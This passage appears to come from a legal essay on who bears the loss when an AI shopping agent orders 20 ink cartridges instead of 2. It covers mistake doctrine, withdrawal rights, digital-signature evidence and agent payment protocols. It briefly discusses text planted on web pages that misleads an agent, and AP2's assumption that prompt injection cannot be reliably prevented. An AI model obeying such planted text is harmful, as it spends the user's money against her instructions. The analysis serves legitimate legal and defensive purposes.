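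Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange. When few offers remained on the exchange, its software miscalculated their positions, flagged them as at risk of not repaying, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The only offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally set its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed the program to use a fixed price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

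Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that their terms had changed. Quoine therefore had to argue that its customers' mistake made the trades invalid.

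Singapore law recognises two forms of unilateral mistake. If the other party actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void. If the other party only ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. English courts seem not to recognise this second, more flexible form. Four of the five judges held that Quoine's argument failed under both forms.

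The majority first found that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about any term of the trades. Both programs had traded exactly as their designers intended. The distinction between these kinds of mistake goes back to *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. A buyer's false belief about the oats does not affect the contract, even if the seller notices it, unless the buyer thinks the seller is *promising* old oats and the seller knows that.

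The consumer has a better case on this point than the traders had, because quantity is a term of the ink purchase and an agent that turns 2 into 20 has not worked as intended. But another part of the majority's reasoning weakens her case in variant (b). The majority compared Quoine's breakdown to one person's lie leading another to accept a third person's offer. The deal stands if the third person neither knew of the lie nor took part in it. In variant (b), the stranger who planted the text is the liar, and the seller is the innocent third person.

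The majority also held that when a deterministic program makes a contract, whether a party knew of a mistake depends on what the programmer knew. The court considers whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer meant to profit from that. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is made, so the test also applies to a person who learns of the problem later and leaves the program running to exploit it.

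Boonen passed this test. He had set the fallback price to keep his program running and protect his firm, and had reduced it twice. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, but he did not think it could only happen by mistake. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed, so what he realised that morning did not count.

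In the ink purchase, a court applying the test would ask what the person who set up the seller's checkout knew. A programmer who merely set no maximum quantity has not tried to exploit anyone. Knowledge the seller gained between setup and the order would matter more. If complaints had shown the seller that AI agents regularly misread "pack of 10" on its product page, and it left the page unchanged because the extra sales were profitable, a court could find that the seller knew of the mistake before the consumer's agent placed the order.

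### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the panel, agreed that there was no mistake about a term but would have set the trades aside under the more flexible form of the doctrine. In his view, the court should consider what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did when he wrote his email. Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Mance also wrote that people who use computers do not agree to every result of a breakdown.

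The majority called this kind of test artificial because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a deal before it was made, and had not bargained for a right to cancel afterwards. Applying the test would give them the review they had chosen to do without. Mance replied that it was more artificial to judge a trade by what a programmer had foreseen many months earlier. He added that the same breakdown could happen without anybody's carelessness, for example if a mouse ate through a cable.

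The majority's argument is strong for professional traders, who want deals to be final and can write rules for errors into their contracts with the exchange. It is weaker for a consumer whose agent buys ink, since she has never negotiated with the seller. But Mance's approach would not help her either if the agent mistakenly ordered 20 cartridges, because a reasonable seller who examined the order would see nothing wrong with it. His approach would help if the agent ordered 2,000, whereas under the majority's test even that order might bind her if the seller's programmer had never thought about such mistakes.

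### Systems that learn

The programmer test works only if somebody decided in advance what the program would do. In *Quoine*, the judges could find the instruction that set the price at 10 bitcoin and ask Boonen why he wrote it. If the seller had used a language model to negotiate with buyers, and the model had accepted an absurd order, there would be no such instruction. The seller may also have rented the model without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

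*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) lists other difficulties with learning systems, which may change their behaviour as they take in new data and may run on code that another program wrote. The trial judge in *Quoine*, Simon Thorley, expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

To decide whether a mistaken transaction can be undone, a court looks at what the party that wants to keep the bargain knew about the mistake. If only the buyer uses a language model and the seller runs ordinary checkout software, the court can still ask what the seller's programmer knew. But once sellers use learning systems too, a court that insisted on a programmer's knowledge would rarely find any, and sellers could keep the benefit of even the most obvious mistakes.

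Several scholars have suggested replacements for the test in *Quoine*. Dhanoa accepts the result in that case but would consider the company that used the program as well as the programmer, including what the company knew, what it told the programmer to do and why it chose that program. A company might buy an off-the-shelf program because it profits from other people's errors. When a lawyer drafts a contract, courts consider the client's intentions as well as the lawyer's, and Dhanoa sees no reason to treat a programmer differently. Dhanoa would also have courts first ask who assumed the risk, as American courts do.

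Vincent Ooi, whose proposal Cheong and Zou summarise, would put the risk of software failure on the party that deploys the software, unless the other party would be unreasonably taking advantage of an obvious mistake. Cheong and Zou prefer statutes against unconscionable conduct. Under Australian consumer law, a whole "system of conduct" can be unconscionable, so a court could examine how a business designed and ran its software without having to find out what anyone thought about a particular sale. In the United States, courts applying section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the main statute on sales of goods, often use a sliding scale. The more unfairly a contract was made, the less one-sided its terms need to be before a court refuses to enforce it.

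Statutes on unconscionability suit cases where a seller designs its website to cause AI agents to make mistakes, but they offer little to a consumer whose own agent made a mistake while buying ink at a fair price from an honest shop. Ooi's proposal seems the most workable for that consumer, and it is close to both Mance's approach and article 8 of the model law. All three depend on how obvious the mistake was, which a court can judge from the order and the circumstances without attributing a state of mind to any program.

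### The cartridges under each rule

The table applies each rule to the 20 cartridges, assuming that the seller saw only the $1,000 mandate, that the parties had not agreed on a call-back, that the seller had nothing to do with the planted text, and that the consumer has not used the ink. It includes the UN convention and UCITA to show how their rules would work, even though the convention excludes consumers and UCITA does not cover ink.

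| Rule | (a) Agent misread her | (b) Planted text | (d) She typed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA 10(1), agreed security procedure | No | No | No |
| UETA 10(2), individual's error | No, the agent erred | No, the agent erred | Probably not, as she used her own agent |
| Convention article 14, input error | No | No | Probably not, for the same reason |
| UCITA 206, electronic mistake | Possibly | Possibly, as fraud | Unlikely, as both programs worked |
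| Model law article 8, unexpected action | No, the seller could not have known | No, the seller could not have known | Not covered |
| American law of unilateral mistake | Possibly, if she cancels before shipping | Possibly, if she cancels before shipping | Possibly, if she cancels before shipping |
| *Quoine*, majority | No | No | No |
| *Quoine*, Mance | No | No | No |
| EU or UK right of withdrawal | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |

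A mandate with an $80 limit would change several of these results in variants (a) and (b), because the seller would have reason to know of the mistake. The buyer could then rely on article 8 and the American law of mistake, and probably on the English and Singapore law of mistake as well. In variant (d), the limit would have the same effect under the law of mistake, since the seller could see that the order did not match it.

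### Sending the cartridges back

The right of withdrawal in the last row applies whether or not there was a mistake. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, and UK regulations that copy it, a consumer who buys goods online may cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If the seller failed to tell her about this right, she has up to 12 months longer. The right is more useful to her than all the rules on mistake combined, because she doesn't have to show who made the error or what the seller knew, and she can cancel even if she accepts that the order was her own act.

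The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, though the consumer usually pays to send the goods back. If she has used one of the cartridges, the seller may reduce the refund for its lost value, whereas under UETA's paragraph (2) she would lose her right to undo the purchase. The directive does not specify whether she may keep 2 cartridges and return 18. If the seller objects, she can return all 20 and order 2. Since June 2026, EU law has required businesses that sell through websites or apps to provide an online withdrawal function, which would let her cancel with a few clicks.

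The right of withdrawal does not cover some other things people ask agents to buy, including hotel rooms booked for particular dates, goods made to the buyer's specifications and food that spoils quickly. The customer with a room in the wrong Paris would therefore have to rely on the hotel's cancellation terms or the law of mistake. Businesses have no right of withdrawal, so a company whose agent ordered 20 cartridges would be in the same position.

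American consumers have no general right to cancel online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations, but it doesn't apply to sales made entirely online. An American who received 20 cartridges would do best to leave the boxes sealed and check the store's returns policy.

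## What does a digital signature prove in a legal dispute?

The rules on mistake and withdrawal apply to an order that the consumer or her agent placed. In variant (c), a thief placed the order using a copy of her agent's private key, so she owes nothing unless an agreement or her carelessness binds her to it. But the seller has a validly signed order for 20 cartridges and cannot tell who sent it. If the consumer refuses to pay, the result may depend on what a judge infers from the signature and which side must supply the rest of the evidence.

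### From the signature to the person

To get from a valid signature to a person who owes $800, a court has to accept four statements:

1. The agent's private key signed this order.
2. The consumer controlled that key.
3. The system that used the key on this occasion was hers.
4. She authorised the order.

Mathematics supports only the first step in the chain. The fourth step is the weak point in variants (a) and (b), where her own agent departed from her instruction, while the theft breaks the chain at an earlier step.

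Even the first statement depends on reliable software and a secure computer, as well as on the mathematics. Biddle (1996), in *Misplaced Priorities*, repeats the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's warning that a faulty key-generation program might produce only 10 million different key pairs. Users would never notice, because no two of them would get the same key, but an attacker's computer could try them all. Netscape's web browser had recently had such a flaw. The seller's computer must also be secure, because an intruder who can alter its list of trusted keys can make it accept a false certificate. An expert witness can test for these faults, and in most disputes nobody will contest the first statement.

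The second statement is much easier to contest. *Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) points out that a person uses her key through a computer, which malicious software may control. (PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system of certificates that connects keys with names.) Such software can copy the key or sign with it unnoticed. A fingerprint check for each signature doesn't fully solve the problem, because the software can wait until the owner approves one message and then sign another in its place.

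Key theft is also hard to notice because a copied key, unlike a stolen purse, stays where it was. The consumer may learn of the theft only when the seller asks for payment.

The signature cannot help a judge choose between her agent and the thief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(valid signature | her agent ordered) ÷ P(valid signature | the thief ordered)

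Anyone who has the key can produce a valid signature, so a valid signature is practically certain whichever of them signed. It therefore doesn't change the odds that one of them signed rather than another. It only excludes people without the key.

Other evidence has to settle the matter. A judge would probably believe the consumer if the cartridges went to an address she has no connection to, or if an expert found key-stealing software on her laptop. The judge would probably not believe her if the cartridges went to her home and she had paid for similar orders before. If her agent's activity log is complete and has no trace of the order, that suggests another program placed it.

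### Whose system used the key?

One of the second and third statements can be true without the other. In variant (c), the consumer still has the key and has never knowingly shared it, but the thief's system used it to place the order. A software fault could cause the same mismatch if a provider runs many customers' agents on one shared key. The fault could put one customer's name on another's order, and the signature would still be valid.

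Engineers have proposed ways to tie a key to a particular system. Ramil and colleagues would register a fingerprint of an agent's model and a profile of its behaviour, so that a check could detect a different model running under the same identity. This might expose a thief who used the key with his own program over many transactions, but a single order for printer ink would provide very little behaviour to compare.

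Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties the key more tightly to the agent by computing a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the agent's private key. A public blockchain checks that the weights match the key each time the agent records a new state. In tests, the chain rejected a substituted network. Suzuki's network has only 416 weights, whereas a large language model has billions. The guarantee also excludes custody of the key and the conduct of the agent's operator, which are the weak points in variant (c). Since the weights come from the key, a thief who copied the key could probably rebuild the network.

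### How "non-repudiation" reached the legislatures

The idea that a digital signature could stop a person from denying an order seems odd, given how much a signature leaves open. Ellison and Schneier trace it to a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography. The idea then passed from cryptography into technical standards and, in the 1990s, into digital signature laws.

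The meaning of "non-repudiation" changed along the way. According to Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), some engineers and e-signature marketers used the term for a legal result, in which the apparent signer "will not be able to deny" having signed. A 1999 internet standard put a "non-repudiation" bit in certificates to mark keys meant for this use. It is hard to see how setting that bit could decide whether a thief had used the signer's computer.

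Lawyers had trouble fitting non-repudiation into the law. In a mailing-list message titled *non-repudiation, was Re: crypto flaw in secure mail standards*, Greg Broiles (2001) complained that its supporters could not say whether it belonged to contract law, evidence or procedure, or whether it created a rebuttable presumption. Another contributor had replied to an earlier message that it was a commercial and cryptographic concept, not a legal one. That answer was inadequate because legislators were already writing the concept into statutes.

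*Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) makes the fullest legal objection. A person can always dispute a handwritten signature as forged or improperly obtained. If she says it is forged, the party relying on it normally has to prove it is genuine. People who want better proof ask a witness to watch the signing. By contrast, a certification authority, the organisation that issues certificates, checks the applicant's identity once, perhaps months before the signing, and is absent when the key is used to sign.

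Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law lets a recipient rely on an agreed verification procedure even when an impostor sent the message. Critics argued that this moves the burden of proof to the supposed sender. An Australian government expert group rejected the article in 1998 because it treated electronic messages differently from paper, and Australia's 1999 statute binds the supposed sender only if she sent the message or authorised it.

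But McCullagh and Caelli did not think restoring the old burden would be enough. When malicious software may have done the signing, both the consumer and the seller would struggle to prove whether she signed, so whoever bears the burden is likely to lose. They therefore wanted people to sign on specially secured equipment, like the separate PIN pads that Australian shops attached to their insecure cash registers.

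Ellison and Schneier thought digital signatures could work reasonably well between businesses that kept single-purpose signing computers off the network, let only approved staff near them, and listed the accepted keys in a paper contract. An AI shopping agent, by contrast, has to sign unattended while connected to the internet, often to buy from a seller its user has never heard of, and it reads web pages that strangers wrote. The critics' objections therefore apply more strongly to agents than to the desktop computers they had in mind.

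### Utah's presumption

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, the first comprehensive statute of its kind, favored the recipient. The state licensed certification authorities under the Act. According to Biddle, the 1996 version applied when a valid certificate from a licensed authority verified a signature. A court then had to presume that the signature belonged to the person named in the certificate, that the signer had intended to sign, and that the recipient knew of no problem with the key.

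Biddle shows the effect with an example adapted from the act's drafters. Susan keeps her private key on a floppy disk. A hacker's virus copies the key when she uses it, and the hacker cashes a $10,000 electronic check on her account and disappears. To escape the loss under the act, Susan must show that she did not sign the check and that she took reasonable care of her key. The act doesn't say whether reasonable care includes keeping viruses off a computer, so she needs a lawyer who understands the technology.

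The drafters described the presumption as mild, saying it only required the person challenging a signature to produce some evidence. Biddle disagreed, because the act also gave digitally signed documents the status of documents acknowledged before a notary. Challenging an acknowledged document generally takes "clear and convincing" evidence, so Susan might lose even if she persuaded a judge that she probably did not sign.

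There is a respectable argument for making the holder of a key prove that it was stolen. The holder decides how to store the key, while a seller in another state can do nothing to protect it. The rule also discourages buyers from falsely claiming theft when they regret a purchase. Some of the drafters originally wanted to go further and hold people strictly liable for failing to protect their keys. But a careful person may still lose a key to a virus and be unable to prove it.

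The act also protected certification authorities much more than the people who used them. Each certificate could state a sum up to which others should rely on it, and a licensed authority that misidentified an applicant was liable only up to that sum. Susan's liability had no such limit. Biddle contrasted her position with that of a cardholder, whose losses federal law capped, usually at $50.

In variant (c), the presumption would help the seller only if a licensed authority had certified the agent's key in the consumer's name. The mandate in the ink purchase is instead the consumer's own statement that the agent's key may spend her money, and no licensed authority vouches for it. If an authority had certified only the consumer's key, the court would presume that she signed the mandate, which she admits, but would presume nothing about who sent the order.

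The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed the act effective 1 May 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*. By then, UETA's attribution rule had applied in Utah for about six years. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Presumptions in Adjudicating Disputes; Liability Allocation* (2023) still contains a near copy of Utah's presumption, also limited to certificates from licensed authorities.

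### Evidence to weigh under UETA

UETA contains no such presumption. Section 9 allows a party to show "in any manner" that an electronic record was a person's act, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. Comment 4 to that section describes key pairs and PINs as information that can link a person to a record. A technical procedure may be the most convincing proof available, and a seller may need it to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. But the drafters did not want courts to give other kinds of proof less weight. The strength of a procedure affects only the weight of the evidence.

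In variant (c) the seller therefore has to persuade the court that the order was the consumer's act. The signature will often be enough if she offers nothing in reply. Once she produces evidence of theft, the court weighs all the evidence together. The seller could strengthen its case by showing that the key was stored in a tamper-resistant chip, which makes it hard for thieves to copy. If the key was in an ordinary file on a laptop, the signature would look equally valid but would be much weaker evidence that the order was hers.

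This approach suits a technology whose security varies so much between products. It costs more to apply, since the parties may need to hire experts even for a dispute over an $800 order. Sellers also cannot know in advance how a judge will weigh their evidence. On balance, it is still better for consumers than Utah's rule, because a judge who finds the evidence evenly matched decides against the seller.

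### Signatures for people and seals for companies in the EU

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company or other legal person creates an electronic seal, which uses much the same cryptography but is meant to show where a document came from and that nobody has altered it.

The regulation gives its strongest effects to "qualified" signatures and seals, which require a certificate from a supervised provider and a certified device to protect the key. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The regulation leaves the details of proof to national law. German courts treat a qualified signature as apparently genuine unless facts raise serious doubt about whether the key holder made the declaration. Italian law presumes that the holder used the signing device unless she proves otherwise.

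For a qualified seal, article 35 itself presumes that the data is intact and that its origin is correct. If a company's qualified seal is on an order for 20 cartridges, the court presumes that the order came from the company and that the number was 20 when the company's key sealed it. The company can try to prove that a thief had the key. The presumption doesn't cover whether the company meant to order 20, or whether the employee or program that applied the seal had authority to do so.

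An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so under eIDAS it cannot sign or seal in its own right. But a company can connect its purchasing agent to the company's own qualified seal. Every order the agent seals then carries the presumption that it came from the company. This is probably the best legal fit for an agent's key in any of the three systems, but it also makes theft of the key more dangerous, because the company would have to prove that the thief's orders were not its own.

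A consumer cannot do the same, because only legal persons can use seals. She could put a qualified signature on the mandate, as the Mandato proposal envisages. Qualified status is harder to get for the agent's later signature on the order, because the regulation requires that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use the key under her "sole control". That seems difficult to reconcile with an agent that signs while she sleeps. For seals, the regulation requires only control. Without qualified status, the agent's signature is still admissible, and a court weighs it much as an American court would.

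| | Utah's act, 1996 version | UETA section 9 | eIDAS Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law presumes | The certificate holder signed, with intent | Nothing | Origin and integrity, for a qualified seal |
| Who has to prove the point if she alleges theft | The consumer | The seller | The company, for its qualified seal; otherwise national law decides |
| Use for an AI agent's key | Only with a certificate from a licensed authority | Any key can serve as evidence | A company's agent can apply the company's seal |

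### When the provider holds the key

This section has so far assumed that the consumer holds her agent's key. Many users never will, because the agent runs on the provider's servers and the provider keeps the key there. The second statement in the chain, that she controlled the key, is then false in the ordinary sense, because at most the provider controlled it on her behalf.

A signature proves less against a user if her provider could have produced it without her. In a dispute between them, it is little better than a shared password. If the provider says its agent signed an order on her instruction and she says she gave none, the signature doesn't support either of them. The seller still knows that the order came from the provider's system, but it needs a contract or other evidence to connect the order with her.

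If the provider holds the consumer's key and a thief breaks into the provider's servers, the consumer has not failed to guard anything, so the argument that she should bear the loss for leaving a key exposed largely disappears. But a single break-in may expose thousands of customers' keys, and a dishonest employee of the provider can use them without breaking in. Under the 1996 model law, that employee's order could be attributed to the consumer if the provider counted as her agent, because the employee obtained the key through his relationship with the provider.

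Older digital signature laws addressed some of this. Under Utah's act, a certification authority that held a customer's key was a fiduciary, so it had to act in the customer's interest, and it could use the key only with her express permission. Biddle also reports that anyone who accepted a certificate on another person's behalf personally vouched that they had authority to do so and that safeguards existed to stop them exceeding any limits on their power to sign. That duty would have suited AI providers. The act imposed these duties on people and companies, so no court would have had to decide the software's legal status.

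In the EU, a company that manages qualified signing keys for its customers must itself be a qualified trust service provider. If the provider breaks the regulation's rules and causes a loss, the law presumes that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. An ordinary AI company is not subject to either rule merely because it stores its customers' agent keys. A consumer with a claim against that company must rely on her contract with it, negligence law, or consumer or data protection law, and she will usually need the company's own records to prove her case.

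### The Post Office's computer

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts presume that such records are right. From 1999 the Post Office ran its branch accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon computer system. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. British courts convicted more than 900 people, mostly subpostmasters, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

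Many of the recorded losses never happened. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and the Scottish Parliament passed a similar act.

English law had made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless the defendant produced some evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster could rarely do so, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports. Seema Misra repeatedly asked for more of the system's data before she went to prison in 2010. In January 2025 the Ministry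 of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption, but only in criminal trials. A reform limited to those trials would not apply to a civil claim for $800.

Signing Horizon's records would not have solved the problem. A signature on a false balance shows only that the balance has not changed since it was signed. A consumer faces the same difficulty if her provider produces a signed log recording that she typed 20. The signature makes later tampering unlikely, but the software may have recorded the wrong number, or somebody with access to the server may have entered it. To test either possibility, she needs the provider's fault reports and a list of who could use the key. A court should at least make the provider hand these over before presuming the log correct.

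## What do agent payment protocols record about the user's consent?

A consumer who disputes an $800 order is in a stronger position if her provider isn't the only company with a record of what she approved. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published protocols (shared rules for the messages that programs exchange) that create signed records of an agent's purchases. Some of these records show that a user approved a specific purchase or a range of purchases. Others show only that a known company's agent came to the shop, so a court couldn't use them to determine whether she wanted 20 cartridges.

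### Google's protocol and its mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases while the user is away. It also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

The 2025 version of AP2 had a Cart Mandate for a user who approves the final basket and an Intent Mandate for one who leaves the agent to buy later. Version 0.2 instead has a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the user's wallet, the card network and the seller's payment processor. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one particular basket or payment.

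The agent drafts the mandates, and the user approves them on a "Trusted Surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. However, it allows one company to supply the agent, the screen and the wallet.

### When the user is at the checkout

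Suppose the consumer's agent has put ink in a basket and she is there to approve the purchase. The record builds up as follows:

1. The seller signs the checkout, which lists the goods and prices, with the seller's key.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate, which contains the signed checkout, and a closed Payment Mandate, which names the seller, the amount and the card. Both include a hash of the checkout, which ties them together.
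3. The Trusted Surface shows her the details, checks her fingerprint or face, and signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to her wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller, who compares the approved checkout with the current one and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and signs a payment receipt, and the seller signs a checkout receipt.

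If the agent had misread her request and put 20 cartridges in the basket, the approval screen should show 20. A sample screen in the documentation, for a $150 rabbit, has columns for name, quantity, price and total. If she approves a screen like that, the record shows that she approved 20 cartridges herself, and she can no longer say that only the agent saw the number.

The card network gets the hash of the checkout but not the list of goods. The network could try to find the list by hashing likely baskets until one matched, so the seller must use a signature scheme that adds randomness.

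### When the user is absent

When the user is not present at checkout, the agent's key signs the closed mandates. The user's key has already signed the open mandates, which name the agent's public key so that no other key can use them. The seller and the payment companies receive both sets of mandates and check them against each other.

In the ink purchase, the consumer signed a mandate months earlier for up to $1,000 at office suppliers. AP2 has no standard limit for a class of shops, so she would have to list suppliers by name. The purchase would then produce these records:

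| Record | Whose key signs | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user's | Allowed sellers: three named suppliers; the agent's public key; expiry date |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user's | Budget: $1,000; repeat purchases: on demand; allowed payees: the same three; hash of the open Checkout Mandate; the agent's public key; expiry date |
| Checkout | The seller's | 20 cartridges at $40; total: $800; order number |
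| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent's | The seller's signed checkout and its hash; hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent's | Payee: the seller; amount: 80000 cents; her card; hash of the checkout; hash of the open Payment Mandate |
| Checkout Receipt | The seller's | Status: success; order number; hash of the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor's | Status: success; payment number; hash of the closed Payment Mandate |

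Her instruction to buy 2 cartridges for at most $80 does not appear in the table. The records would be identical in variant (a), where the agent misread her, and variant (b), where planted text misled it. The thief in variant (c) could also produce them, but he would need copies of her two open mandates as well as the agent's private key.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. Its sample mandate, for a $199 pair of sneakers with a $200 limit, expires after an hour. The protocol also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for overlapping purchases, and allows repeat purchases only if the mandate expressly permits them.

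If a dispute follows, someone has to combine the two halves of the record. The card network has a Payment Mandate for $800, but only the agent or the seller can supply the Checkout Mandate that lists 20 cartridges. Version 0.2 doesn't specify how long they must keep it or how anyone else can obtain it.

### A mandate for two cartridges

AP2 could have recorded the consumer's actual limits. If the agent had drafted new open mandates for the task, they could have included these two constraints, shown here in simplified form:

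```
checkout.line_items
    acceptable_items: "Black ink cartridge"
    quantity: 2

payment.amount_range
    currency: USD
    max: 8000
```

The order for 20 would then fail two checks. The seller must check that the quantities in the basket exactly match the line items, so an order for one cartridge would fail too. The wallet must compare the $800 payment with the maximum of 8000 cents ($80) before it releases a payment token.

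Splitting the record between mandates affects what the seller can be expected to know, which matters under the law on authority and mistake. The seller has to read the quantity in the Checkout Mandate but may never see the $80 limit in the Payment Mandate. If a consumer set only a spending limit, her wallet's check would protect her, but she might find it hard to prove that the seller knew of the limit.

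AP2 also restricts what the seller sees, to protect privacy. The agent may reveal only the parts of an open mandate that the seller needs to check this purchase, so the ink seller would not learn which other suppliers were on the list. If the seller can't tell whether the basket fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself.

The limits work only if all software interprets them the same way, and the documentation is inconsistent about the units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet whose programmers followed the example would read 8000 as $8,000 instead of $80 and allow the $800 order, and the mandate's signature would still be valid.

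The agent drafts the mandate, so it can also introduce a misreading before the consumer approves the draft. In variant (d), she typed 20 herself, so an accurate draft would contain her mistake.

### Whose key counts as the user's?

AP2 allows two arrangements for the user's signature. In one, a bank or another trusted issuer gives the user a digital credential, which she uses to sign through a wallet or similar application. The seller relies on the issuer to ensure that this application signs only after she consents. The same credential can authorise many agents, even if the seller does not know their providers.

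In the other, called the Trusted Agent Provider model, the provider shows the mandate on its own screen, obtains the user's consent and signs with the provider's key. The provider must ensure the agent cannot use that key. This is simpler to set up, but each seller and payment company has to decide which providers to trust. The sample open mandates in AP2 use this arrangement, with a signing key labeled "agent-provider-key-1".

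The provider's signature, like any made with a key the provider holds, is weaker evidence against the consumer than her own would be, because it records only the provider's statement that she approved. AP2's designers describe the records from either arrangement as "non-repudiable", but when the provider signs, the signature only stops the provider from denying that its key made the statement.

### Proof that the shop recognises the agent

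Web Bot Auth, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare promotes, addresses the simpler problem of how a website can tell which company's program is visiting. The company that runs the program publishes a public key, and the program attaches a signature to each request. In its basic form, the signature covers the website's address, the period when the signature is valid and a reference to the key. It doesn't cover a basket of goods or anything the user has approved.

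Unlike a user-agent string, the signature is hard to fake, because creating it requires the company's private key. The signature wouldn't have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because a company can leave it out if it doesn't want a shop to identify its agent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same method and adds a registry of approved agents. Visa instructs developers to have the seller's system reconstruct the signed text from the incoming request and check it with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that sellers, or the companies that handle their web traffic, check the signatures against the registry. The payment company Eco describes the protocol as an identity layer that sits in front of whatever payment system the seller uses and doesn't move money itself.

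According to Visa, an agent's message can include three kinds of information:

- "Agent Intent" indicates that a trusted agent wants to look at or buy a specific product.
- "Consumer Recognition" indicates whether the consumer has an account with the seller or has dealt with the seller before.
- Payment information, which is optional, lets the agent use the seller's preferred checkout or payment method.

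The word "intent" could mislead a judge here, because it refers to the agent's purpose and not to anything the user signed. Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes an agent with "a specific shopping mission". In variant (a), an approved agent whose purpose is to buy 20 cartridges would pass the check. The consumer may have approved something when she connected her card, but the signature on the agent's message doesn't show what.

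Recognition is still useful evidence because it lets the seller identify which company to contact about a strange order and reject impostors who lack an approved agent's key.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard separates proof of the agent's identity from proof of the user's approval. Its Agent Pay service uses Web Bot Auth to recognise agents, according to Legal Context Protocol, a website that documents these schemes. For the user's approval, Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard describes as a "tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized".

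The record has up to three layers. The card issuer signs the first, which links the consumer to her card and lasts about a year. The consumer signs the second, which contains her approval. If she is present for the purchase, she confirms its final details and the agent only passes them on, according to the copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, a software index. If she is absent, the second layer sets limits, and the agent adds a third layer recording the purchase it chose.

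For the 20 cartridges, the card issuer would sign to identify the consumer and her card, the consumer would sign to approve spending up to $1,000, and the agent would sign the $800 order. Unlike with AP2's provider-signed mandates, the chain of signatures starts with the card issuer, which already knows its customer and has no stake in whether the agent misread her.

*Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*, from Mobile ID World, notes that no single company sees the whole record. The Paypers reports that when the user is absent, the seller should still see enough to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. A cautious ink seller could then query an order for 20. The scheme's designers leave dispute resolution and key management outside its scope, so it doesn't determine who wins if the consumer says a thief had her key.

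### Linking an agent to a person or a company

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to record an agent's authority that doesn't depend on a payment. It extends OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. One digital token identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. A third, the delegation token, links the two and records what the agent may do for the user.

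South and colleagues propose letting people write permissions in ordinary language, which software would translate into precise rules that people can audit. In the ink purchase, a rule might allow the agent to spend $80 on printer supplies. A seller could check the delegation before dealing with the agent, but would need another record, such as AP2's signed checkout, to show which goods the agent bought.

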